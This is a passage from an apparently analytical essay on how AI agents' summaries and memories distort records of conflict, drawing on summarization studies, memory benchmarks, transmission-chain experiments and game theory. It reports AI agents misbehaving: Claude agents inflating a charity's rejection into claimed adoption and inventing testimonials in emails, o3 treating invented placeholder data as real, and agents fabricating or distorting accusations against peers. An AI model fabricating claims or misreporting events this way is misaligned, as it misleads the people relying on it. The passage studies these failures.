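Kwon then tested which wordings an agent would act on. Five models had to grant or refuse Alice's requests. The prompt included one line about her status, which was always false because she had only a viewer's rights. When the line read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. Adding "a user states" made a large difference for only one model. With "a user thinks", none of the models wrongly granted any requests. With "probably", the two Claude models wrongly granted none and the other three granted fewer, while most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion.

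This suggests that naming the source of an accusation gives less protection than one might expect. "Alder states that Birch skipped the tests" and "Alder thinks that Birch skipped the tests" both identify the accuser, but if Kwon's result carries over, only "thinks" would make the reader hesitate. A summarizer could therefore do damage just by changing "thinks" to "states". However, the scenarios were few and hand-built, and they concerned access rights, where a model may use different cues than when judging a colleague.

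Summaries of conversations also often leave out who made a claim. In the human-annotated chats that Ramnath and colleagues studied, 20.8 percent of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. Many of these errors came at the start of the summary, which covered the person's reasons for wanting help. In the invented example from the first section, this error turns Birch's excuse about Cedar's spreadsheet into the official reason for the missed deadline.

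A claim can also be true when somebody makes it and false later. Kwon fed both products whole sessions in which Alice was an administrator at first. When the session also mentioned that she had lost the role, the products updated their records, and the agent granted none of the 16 requests it should have refused. When she lost the role in a session the products weren't given, they kept the old fact in all four cases, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Cedar's memory could likewise keep an accusation that Alder withdrew in a private message Cedar never saw.

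When an agent summarizes its own memory, it can lose the fact that a detail was made up. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3, an OpenAI model, got stuck while creating a Twitter account and proposed a made-up username and password as placeholders. The Village's organizers suspected that o3 would forget the details were invented after compressing its memory a few times. They checked and found that o3 often made up placeholder data and later treated it as real, a habit none of the other agents had.

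### Who said what, and why

Ramnath and colleagues studied summaries by a model from late 2024, so their results are best read as a starting point. Annotators found at least one *hallucination*, a statement that the conversation does not support, in 70.3 percent of the summaries. Most types of hallucination, which include naming the wrong speaker and linking the wrong facts, each appeared in about 15 to 30 percent of summaries. Each chat had only two speakers, which is about the easiest case for telling speakers apart.

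The annotators also marked places where the summarizer had added an explanation, such as a reason for something a speaker said. These additions came mostly at the end of a summary, where the model tended to comment. In a record of conflict, a closing comment about why Birch was late could easily introduce a motive.

Newer models make fewer such errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models answer questions about 20 meetings with 4 to 105 speakers each. They used an automated search to look for natural questions that each model was likely to get wrong. A separate judge model scored each answer for accuracy and completeness, without being given the search's reason for picking the question. GPT-4.1-mini failed on 15.3 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1 percent and GPT-5.2-chat on 5.2 percent.

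The researchers also sorted the failures by type. Multiplying each type's share by the model's failure rate gives a rough idea of how often it occurred among all answers:

| Error | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague remark becomes a confident claim | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| The wrong speaker | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| A tentative discussion becomes a decision | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
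| An invented or overly specific commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| The wrong intention or reason | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker about a fifth as often as GPT-4.1-mini, and seldom got a speaker's reasons wrong. It did no better than GPT-4.1 on invented commitments, which occur when a model summarizes a general discussion as a particular person agreeing to do a particular task. This may be the most troublesome error in the table for a conflict history. An agent will not do a task it never agreed to, so a later summary can record a broken promise even if the summarizer reads its earlier notes correctly.

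These rates need some adjustment before they say much about summaries. The search went looking for hard questions. In a comparison on five of the meetings, it found failures in 7.1 percent of answers, while questions chosen with less guidance found them in 2.9 percent. On the other hand, a summary makes many claims at once. If a summarizer attributes 50 remarks and gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.6 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong name is

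1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

All three models also failed more often on informal design meetings than on parliamentary sessions (7.0 versus 3.4 percent for GPT-5.2-chat). Khairy and colleagues associate this with quick changes of topic, which happen in busy group chats too. The models worked from written transcripts, so they could not have confused speakers' voices.

Exaggeration is harder to count because people disagree about where it begins. Ramnath and colleagues include it in a broader category of wording that changes the meaning of what somebody said. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find these errors, and the models scored 55 and 52 percent on a scale where guessing gives 50. The same models scored 71 and 73 percent when looking for a wrong speaker. The researchers suggest that the models accept changes of meaning that human annotators do not. A model that accepts "keeps breaking promises"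 as a fair paraphrase of one missed deadline will probably also write such paraphrases.

### Where errors enter a stored memory

When an agent gives a wrong answer about the past, it may have stored the event incorrectly, failed to update the record, or made the mistake while writing the answer. Most tests check only the answer, but *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks each step separately.

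One study used long, generated conversations between 20 simulated users and an assistant, containing about 15,000 facts that a memory system ought to store. After each session, it compared what the system had stored with what it should have stored. It is an *extraction* error if a user describes getting over an old dislike of parrots and the system stores "dislikes parrots", and an *updating* error if a user's health has worsened to "poor" but the record still has it as "good". GPT-4o then answered questions from the stored facts, which tested extraction, updating and answering together.

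The table shows the results for six commercial and open-source systems, in percent. (Zep has no function that would let the researchers read out what it extracted.)

| System | Facts it stored | Accuracy of its entries | Updates: correct / wrong / missed | Answers: correct / wrong / missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 / 0.4 / 37.5 | 67.2 / 15.2 / 17.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 / 0.3 / 75.2 | 54.7 / 19.3 / 26.1 |
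| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 / 0.5 / 74.0 | 53.0 / 19.2 / 27.8 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 / 1.2 / 82.5 | 54.1 / 22.2 / 23.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 / 0.6 / 94.3 | 35.3 / 30.0 / 34.7 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 / 0.4 / 52.3 | 55.5 / 21.9 / 22.6 |

No system's entries were more than 62 percent accurate. Mem0's entries about facts on the researchers' list scored 86 percent, so the remaining third of its entries must have averaged only about 14 percent. Mem0 was fairly reliable about what mattered, but it also added a good deal of material that was wrong or unsupported.

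The rates of wrong updates are low because the systems made few updates, since they could not revise facts they had never stored. Of the updates that Memobase did make, nearly 10 percent were wrong, compared with less than 1 percent for MemOS.

The missed updates are the bigger worry for records of blame, because an apology, a withdrawn accusation or a late delivery is an update to an existing record. Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates.

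Chen and colleagues also planted false claims by having the assistant say something untrue about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS stored 55 percent of these claims, and the other systems stored between 19 and 48 percent. The situation is quite similar when one agent accuses another in a group chat and the accused is busy elsewhere. MemOS was also the best at storing real facts. This tradeoff may be hard to avoid, because a system that writes down more will record more real breaches and more imaginary ones.

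When the researchers padded each user's history with unrelated material, to about a million tokens, the entries became less accurate in all five systems they could measure. Supermemory's accuracy fell from 61 to 30 percent.

None of these conversations involved a dispute between agents. Some of the wrong answers may also come from GPT-4o, now an old model, rather than from the memory it was reading. The extraction and update figures avoid that problem, though GPT-4o also did the scoring.

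### The agent that the others voted out

In March 2026 the Village agents spent several days building a role-playing game together while some of them tried to sabotage it. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. Every morning each agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed, and a majority vote removed a suspect until the end of the day, when all agents revealed their roles.

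One of the players, Opus 4.5 (Claude Code), works by typing commands instead of clicking on a screen. It had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day a Village administrator explained that the failure had been real. According to Kozobarich, the agents acknowledged this but decided that their vote should stand. One of them later recorded the incident in its memory as Claude Code "falsely claiming platform issues".

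That entry correctly records a claim of platform issues, but the word "falsely" presents the claim as a lie, and the quoted words don't mention the administrator's correction. An agent that reads them in a later session has good reason to distrust Claude Code the next time something breaks.

The other agents had good reason to believe it. According to AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, another machine-written profile, sign-in problems had repeatedly blocked the agent, once for more than 45 minutes. For a while nobody else could see the code it submitted, so other agents had to submit copies for it. They also had reason to suspect Claude Code of sabotage, since it was a saboteur on Day 339 and hid an egg-laying monster in the game. On Day 344 it was an ordinary player. Kozobarich does not date the vote, so the agents may have removed a real saboteur, though they would still have been wrong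 about the failure.

The published account does not establish why the agent's entry kept the accusation but not the correction. Compaction may have removed the correction before the agent wrote the entry. The agent could also have seen the correction and left it out, either because it did not believe the administrator or because the group had just decided to let the verdict stand and having someone to blame helped justify that decision. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what was in the agent's context when it wrote the entry.

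Another vote in the same game is a reason not to blame summaries too quickly. Tekofsky writes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that technical problems had made GPT-5 rather quiet on the first day, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that it had found the word "EGG" hidden in the blank spaces of a script by GPT-5. There was no such pattern, and DeepSeek had assigned the letters E and G to some untidy indentation until the result looked like a message. Every other agent went along with the claim, and they voted out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur in the game.

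DeepSeek had the original script, so the false evidence did not come from a summary. A summarizer that already suspects an agent might also find false evidence in a complete log. The game probably made this error more likely than it would be in ordinary work, because it told the agents to expect deception and rewarded them for finding it.

### The charity that declined

Records can inflate good news as easily as blame. While the Village agents were working on a goal of reducing global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one of them, Heifer International, answered. It wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to AI Village both messages were explicit rejections. (Kozobarich mentions a single polite rejection that was probably automatic.)

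Opus 4.1 understood that the charity Heifer had rejected the agents' tool. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had at least engaged with the email, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". The agents then noted in memory that future emails should mention the claimed validation.

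The agents exaggerated the claim further in later emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, though o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and claimed that one or two other organizations were about to join. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes a version in which Heifer's staff were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut their screening time by 90 percent.

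Sonnet 4.5 misread the rejection while reasoning about the email itself, before anyone had summarized it. Memory then clearly reinforced the claim by putting "social proof" in front of the agents every time they wrote another email. When the organizers looked at Opus 4.1's memory, they found its own note of the rejection alongside Sonnet's claim of social proof. Both entries were in every prompt Opus received, but it never compared them, so having a complete record did not prevent the exaggeration.

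The same agents also exaggerated when there was no false claim in memory to mislead them. In another campaign, they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Most started truthfully, but after five to ten emails they were describing teachers who used the game every day and citing invented testimonials. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the facts in all seven of its emails. The organizers found no stated intention to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning. One agent's only explanation for its made-up user numbers was that they would "demonstrate relevance".

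In two weeks the Claude agents wrote about 300 emails across the two campaigns, and AI Village found that most contained errors or inventions. That rate comes from sales emails by a few models, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent's private notes are wrong. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from memory. Testing that would require running the campaign again with agents that could see the original rejection each time they wrote.

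The puzzle emails suggest that the purpose of the text mattered at least as much. The agents were trying to persuade people, and nearly all their errors made the product look better. An agent that writes a memory note after a quarrel may also have a purpose, such as justifying its refusal or a vote it just cast, and its errors could then make the other agent look guiltier.

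## Do safety-trained models soften conflict when they summarize it?

A summary can also make an agent look less guilty than it is. Developers train most language models to avoid hostile text, and these models might therefore describe a hostile act too mildly. Alder's memory could then record that Birch was "a little late" when Birch had broken a promise and lied about it.

Recent experiments show fairly clearly that models remove insults and tone down anger. There is much less evidence that they hide or excuse the act that caused the anger, and hardly any on whether safety training is responsible.

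### What the hypothesis claims

A *base model* has learned only to predict text, including the rude and hostile text in its training data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid output that people consider harmful, and often release the result as an "instruct" version. The *softening hypothesis* is that training against harmful or hostile text makes a model describe hostile acts more mildly, even when nobody asks it to be tactful.

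Suppose readers rate how serious an act was on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *q* be the average rating from people who read the full log, and *r* the average from people who read only the summary. The amount of softening is

*d* = *q* − *r*

If readers of the log rate a broken promise 7 and readers of the summary rate it 4, *d* is 3. A negative *d* means the summary exaggerates. The hypothesis predicts a higher average *d* when the safety-trained version of a model writes the summary than when the base version does.

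Comparing summaries of hostile and friendly acts can help show whether safety training causes the softening. A summarizer with a bland style might turn "Birch deleted Alder's work" into "Birch changed some files", and "Birch worked all night to save Alder's report" into "Birch helped with the report". Safety training teaches models to avoid hostility but doesn't obviously teach them to play down kindness. If summaries tone down kind acts as much as hostile ones, the cause is probably a general habit of restrained writing.

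### Softer words or missing facts

A calm sentence can still report a betrayal. Suppose Birch promises to keep Alder's draft private and then gives it to Cedar, and Alder calls Birch a lying backstabber. Here are four possible summaries:

| Version | Summary | Names Birch as responsible? | Reports the broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "Birch, that lying backstabber, broke its promise and gave Alder's draft to Cedar." | Yes | Yes |
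| Plain | "Birch promised to keep Alder's draft private and then gave it to Cedar." | Yes | Yes |
| No culprit | "Cedar now has a copy of Alder's private draft." | No | No |
| No act | "Alder and Birch have different expectations about sharing drafts." | No | No |

The plain version loses only the insult. An agent that follows tit-for-tat would treat Birch the same way after reading either the plain version or the hostile one. The insult does show how upset Alder was and perhaps how likely Alder is to retaliate, but only the versions that omit the culprit or the act would change how the agent treats Birch.

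Most studies of tone cannot distinguish these cases, because a program that scores text for rudeness or anger would give the last three versions similarly low scores. A lower anger score is therefore weak evidence that a summary has lost the facts.

### A story of betrayal, rewritten 100 times

The most detailed evidence comes from a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each model rewrites the text it received from the one before. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times and ended every run with an extra step in which the model shared the text with a human reader.

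This resembles repeated compaction, except that real compaction also adds new events in each round and the summarizer usually has a task to continue.

One experiment started with five social media posts by someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. In the angry one, the writer says their employers "stabbed me in the back and forced me out" and hopes the place burns to the ground. A model rewrote the posts, and another model chose which of the five emotions best fitted each rewritten post. The table shows how often it chose the original emotion.

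| Original emotion | After 100 rewritings | After one more, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The story of betrayal almost always stayed angry through 100 rewritings, though it became somewhat milder. Its average rating rose from 1.28 to 2.24 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). If the models had a strong tendency to remove hostility, the anger should have disappeared long before the hundredth rewriting.

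Disgust almost disappeared, and the judge most often classified what was left as hope (61 percent) or anxiety (33 percent). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model strips out moral condemnation, but the content of the posts is a simpler possible explanation. The angry post describes an event, in which the company forced the author out. The disgusted post is mostly insults, calling the company a "revolting cesspool" and its people vile, and it mentions corruption without saying what anyone did. Without the insults, it is about a person who has escaped to a new job, which sounds hopeful.

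The judge also had no "neutral" option, so it had to assign even a flat text to one of the five emotions. The rewritten disgust posts had an average rating of 4.09, where 4 is neutral, so many of them may have been closer to flat than to hopeful. With only one post per emotion, the experiment cannot show whether rewriting tends to remove disgust or only removed it from this post. For a conflict history, the difference between the two posts suggests that "Birch gave my draft to Cedar" would outlast "Birch is vile", and losing the insult would be fairly harmless.

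The extra step for a human reader had a much larger effect on anger than the 100 steps before it. The share of angry posts fell from 94 to 59 percent, and 37 percent now came across as hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara think training for helpfulness is the reason, because the model treats a helpful message to a person as a positive one. They did not test this with a model without such training. If the effect is general, an agent could keep a frank memory for itself and still send its human supervisor a rosier account of the same quarrel.

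The same study also gives a reason to doubt that the model mainly softens hostility. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote five mostly cheerful posts about the same move, ranging from a flat announcement to wild excitement. On a 7-point scale of emotional intensity, the most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, which left it flatter than a post that fell from 3.16 to 1.83. Excitement about a new job is not harmful, so a general tendency toward restrained prose explains this better than safety training does.

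There may also be a positive tilt. The joyful post in the first experiment stayed at 6.81 on the 7-point positivity scale, while all three negative posts moved toward the middle. This is close to the comparison between hostile and friendly acts needed to test the hypothesis, but the experiment compared feelings about a job and used only one model.

### What else the chains lost

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, such as names, dates and quotes. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 items (34 percent) remained, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

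In the article, a councilman votes against the plan and warns of cost overruns. Only 1 percent of people who read the final versions could identify him, while 88 percent could give the share of residents who supported the plan. The chains seem to have kept the headline and dropped the details, whichever side the details favored. Only 2 percent of readers could give the number of jobs the project would create, which is good news, so the loss of the councilman may not reflect a bias against disagreement.

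A text about data privacy lost more of its disagreement. It described three views, introduced with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes", and said that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 percent. The model often replaced the views with an impersonal framework. A judge model rated how much each text presented an analytical structure instead of viewpoints that people hold, and the average rating rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on a 5-point scale. The study counted views by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some that survived in other words.

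This is perhaps the most worrying result for a conflict history, because a summarizer could likewise turn a dispute over a broken promise into a list of project challenges, with nobody blamed. However, the privacy text described no wrongdoing and attributed its views to unnamed observers. An accusation against a named agent may be harder to soften in this way.

The model also moved claims toward medium confidence. The researchers wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. If the same happens to accusations, repeated summaries would weaken "Birch always lies" and strengthen "Birch might have lied".

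### The nearest test of training as the cause

Gemini 3.0 Flash has already had its safety training, so these chains cannot show what the training changed. An older experiment, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. It ran chains of 50 steps with six models that are now well out of date, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The chains started from 20 texts written by people, and the models were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. *Toxicity*, which a separate program scored as the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, fell quickly to nearly zero.

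One of the starting texts is an angry message to a former friend. The writer says that the friend falsely accused them of lying, ran away when they proved it with quotations, would not apologize and sneered at their combat record in Vietnam. It ends in a string of insults. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the writer is ending the friendship because the other person

- won't apologize for accusing them of dishonesty,
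- ignored evidence,
- made disrespectful comments about their time in Vietnam.

The worst insults and exact quotations are gone, but the main accusations remain and are still aimed at the right person. This is roughly the plain version in the table of summaries above.

The result depended heavily on the instruction. When GPT-3.5 had to continue the message instead, the chain ended in a loving farewell to a dead friend, and when it had to take inspiration from the message, the chain ended in an essay on empathy. Summarizing is most like rephrasing, and the overall scores for rephrasing fit this example. Toxicity fell sharply, but the spread of positive and negative texts stayed much the same. The models seem to have removed the rudeness but kept most of the bad news.

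Perez and colleagues also measured how strongly a chain pulls texts toward a common end point. They fitted a straight line to the results:

final toxicity = *I* + *s* × initial toxicity

If the slope *s* is 0, every text ends at the same level, however toxic it was at first. If *s* is close to 1, the differences between texts persist. The strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. The end point, *I*/(1 − *s*), is the level that another chain would leave unchanged. For example, with *I* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, a text that starts at 0.9 finishes one chain at 0.10 and a second at 0.02, and the end point is about 0.011.

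The researchers then compared the base and instruct versions of two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. The instruct versions pulled toxicity down more strongly, but the level they pulled it toward was not clearly different. The researchers suggest that base models may also reduce toxicity because developers had already filtered toxic material out of the training data. It is also possible that most ordinary writing is polite, so a model that drifts toward typical text becomes more polite even without safety training.

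This supports a small part of the hypothesis, that later training strengthens a tendency to remove rudeness. Even for that part the cause is uncertain, because instruct training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the model may behave differently because it understands "rephrase". The toxicity score also doesn't measure whether a chain preserves what the agents did to each other, which matters more. "Birch promised to keep Alder's draft private and then gave it to Cedar" is not a rude sentence, so a chain could erase the betrayal without changing the score.

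### Models also hold on to bad news

Other chain experiments suggest the opposite. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies of how people pass on stories. In five experiments, the model showed the same preferences as people, favoring threats, social information, and negative over positive content. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, describes the model's task as summarizing.

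A broken promise is negative and social, and it may be a threat to its victim, so these results suggest that a summary is fairly likely to keep it. This is consistent with the loss of toxicity if models use different criteria for what to include and how to word it. A summarizer might keep the betrayal because it is striking, then report it politely.

The Gemini chains, which used a newer model than ChatGPT-3, show a similar hint. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts gives four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. After 100 steps, 29 percent of the key phrases in the argument about violence and safety remained, slightly more than in the argument for free speech and about twice the share in the argument about the university's reputation. Readers of the final version also gave safety a higher importance rating than readers of the original did. Across this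 text and another on housing, arguments for and against a proposal survived about equally well, so the model did not simply favor the agreeable side.

### Summaries of interviews, reviews and news

An agent's first summary also matters because later ones build on it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested how four small or older models summarized 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each interview and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the share of all summaries whose classification differed from the interview's, by direction of change.

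| Summarizer | Negative became neutral | Neutral became negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.1% | 7.3% |

Softening was more common with all four models, but only slightly so with Llama-3-8B. Negative interviews almost never became positive. When the models summarized 1,000 product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 21 percent of summaries. This may have been the most common change because more of the reviews were positive than negative, but safety training still does not explain why a model would tone down praise for a product.

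Summaries can also add drama. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined one-sentence news summaries by 27 systems for *framing*, meaning wording or emphasis that favors one interpretation of an event. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than human writers did. In one example, a human wrote that shops in South Africa had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. The study labeled summaries only as framed or not framed, so it can't show whether softening or exaggeration is more common.

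The largest recent study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), covers 41,331 AI summaries of 13,777 political news articles. The summaries came from three web browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Automatic classifiers rated the emotions in each article and summary.

| Emotion | Toned down, when the article had it | Added, when the article did not |
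|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The classifier found strong anger in 791 articles, but in only 37 of Edge's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 249 of Comet's. Its anger ratings agreed with human ratings 80 percent of the time in a small sample, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decrease is hard to doubt.

The summaries were more reliable on facts. On average, the source article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted only 2.5 percent. But this check cannot detect a hostile act that the summary leaves out.

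Criticism was also harder to neutralize than praise in articles about Republicans. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2 percent of the favorable articles but only 22.6 percent of the unfavorable ones. The two figures were almost equal for Democrats. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles to find out why. Praise often came from the choice of words and quotes, which a summarizer can easily make neutral. Criticism was more often about what politicians and parties stood for or did, and the summaries tended to keep it. Summaries may also keep agents' complaints, which are usually about something a partner did.

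Some summaries were more fearful or more negative than the original articles. The researchers looked at articles for which this happened in all three browsers and found that the summaries had typically condensed the criticism into short, blunt claims and dropped hedges and mitigating context. One summary said that Donald Trump had made no attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, when the article said that he had made few.

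Xia and colleagues could not determine the cause, because the companies do not disclose how their summarizers work. Edge toned down 73 percent of the angry articles, compared with 53 percent for Chrome and 42 percent for Comet. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes as a "neutral" one. A hidden instruction to be neutral could lead any model that follows instructions to tone down anger, with or without safety training.

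### Criticism of other people's work

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models write about others' research when they have to supply the judgment themselves. The study took 1,746 scientific papers and removed sentences that cite earlier work. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote replacements from the surrounding text. The models wrote a supportive sentence in 12.5 to 31.1 percent of cases where the human author had criticized the earlier work or contrasted it with their own, but a critical sentence in only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of cases where the author had been supportive.

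The human authors had supported and criticized earlier work about equally often (21 and 19 percent of citations), so the models' preference for support does not come from a lopsided set of examples. But the result is more relevant to gaps in a log than to criticism that was recorded, because the models never saw the missing sentences, whereas a summarizer would have read the criticism it softens. If Birch delivers late and nobody comments, for example, a summarizer might supply a charitable reading.

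*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift when models edit a text they can see. The models made essays about self-driving cars more positive, and in one example the edit removed the drawbacks altogether, which changed the content as well as the tone. But the edits also made the essays more emotional, whereas the browser summaries made the news less emotional. Both results come from models with safety training, so the task must also affect how the tone changes.

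### Which part of the evidence is strong

Strong evidence from different tasks and from both old and recent models shows that summaries use gentler language than their sources. The evidence that summaries make hostile acts look less serious is much weaker, because these studies rarely measured it. Where the texts allow a comparison, the summaries preserved accusations about particular acts rather well. The main exception is the privacy text, which contained no accusations but whose disagreements between people were summarized as impersonal topics.

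Safety training plausibly causes some of the gentler language, but probably not all of it. The same kinds of models also toned down excitement, praise and excessive certainty. A preference for moderate prose would explain all of these changes, and developers may well instill that preference during the same later training without safety in mind.

An agent's summary is therefore more likely to omit Alder's outrage than the fact that Birch missed a deadline. Losing the outrage affects Alder's next decision less than losing the missed deadline would, unless Alder uses the tone of its notes to judge how serious the breach was. The effect of softening on cooperation also depends on the game, because a milder record can act like forgiveness.

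### The missing experiment

A direct test would have at least two versions of one model, a base model and a safety-trained one, summarize the same log of defections. A third version, trained to follow instructions but not to avoid hostile text, would help separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Base models often fail to follow a bare request for a summary, so the experimenter should show every version the same few example logs with their summaries.

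The log should include several kinds of defection, such as a broken promise, a lie and a deleted file, along with friendly acts of similar importance. Each defection should appear with insults in one copy of the log and without them in another. If the summaries of both copies describe the act the same way, the model is reacting to the act rather than the language around it.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) varies blame in reports of political violence in West Africa by changing a few words at a time, for example by adding "in self-defense" or "unprovoked" or by replacing one actor with another. Each altered report has a control with a harmless change of wording. An experimenter could do the same with "Birch deleted the file", adding "by accident" in one copy and "after promising not to" in another, and check whether the summaries preserve the difference.

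Raters who do not know which model wrote a summary would then score three things:

| Score | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does the summary report the act? | "There was some confusion about the files." |
| Agency | Does it say who did it, and whether it was deliberate? | "Alder's file disappeared." |
| Severity | How serious does the act seem, from 0 to 10? | "Birch tidied up Alder's file." |

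For friendly acts, the severity question becomes how generous the act seems, and *d* is the drop in that rating. The effect that training has on hostility in particular is then

(*d*<sub>safe, hostile</sub> − *d*<sub>base, hostile</sub>) − (*d*<sub>safe, friendly</sub> − *d*<sub>base, friendly</sub>)

Suppose the safety-trained version lowers the ratings of hostile acts by 3 points and of friendly acts by 2, while the base version lowers both by 1. The result is (3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1. Training made the summaries of hostile acts 2 points milder, but 1 of those points comes from a general blandness that affects friendly acts too.

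Raters can judge severity only for acts that a summary mentions. If the safety-trained version omitted the worst defections and described the rest accurately, its severity scores would still look accurate. Therefore, the experimenter should compare severity only for acts that appear in both versions' summaries, and report separately how many acts each version left out.

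## What does game theory predict when the record is wrong?

A summary that omits or softens a defection can lead an agent to cooperate when it would otherwise have retaliated, and a summary that reports one that never happened can start a quarrel. Game theorists have studied such mistakes since the 1980s as *noise*, a term that covers two kinds of error. In an *error of implementation*, a player means to cooperate but defects, perhaps because a file fails to upload, and both players see the defection. In an *error of perception*, a player's record of an act differs from the act.

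A bad summary is an error of perception, and one of the best-known remedies for noise works only for errors of implementation.

Nobody has measured how often AI agents' summaries miss or invent defections, so the error rates below are illustrative. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Two tit-for-tat players with faulty records

Suppose Alder and Birch both play tit-for-tat, but each sees only its own record of the other's last move. The *missed-defection rate*, *a*, is the probability that a real defection is recorded as cooperation or not recorded at all. The *false-defection rate*, *b*, is the probability that a cooperative act is recorded as a defection. Assume for now that errors are independent and that each affects only the next move.

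Let *d* be the probability that a player defects in a given round. Its partner will defect in the next round if it records a defection, which can happen in two ways. Either the player defected and the record is right, with probability *d*(1 − *a*), or the player cooperated and the record is wrong, with probability (1 − *d*)*b*. In the long run the share of defections stops changing from round to round, so

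*d* = *d*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *d*)*b*

This simplifies to *da* = (1 − *d*)*b*, which gives *d* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). The long-run share of cooperation is therefore

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

| Missed defections (*a*) | False defections (*b*) | Long-run cooperation | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 2% | 94% | 2.93 |
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 1.47 |

With perfect records, both players would cooperate in every round and earn 3. Surprisingly, the second row shows that players do far better when records miss almost a third of all defections than when they miss one in fifty.

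A false defection starts a feud because it provokes real retaliation, which the partner then answers. The feud continues until one player misses a defection. When each move answers the one before, peace lasts an average of 1/*b* moves and a feud lasts an average of 1/*a*. In the third row, these averages are about 10 moves of peace and 50 of retaliation.

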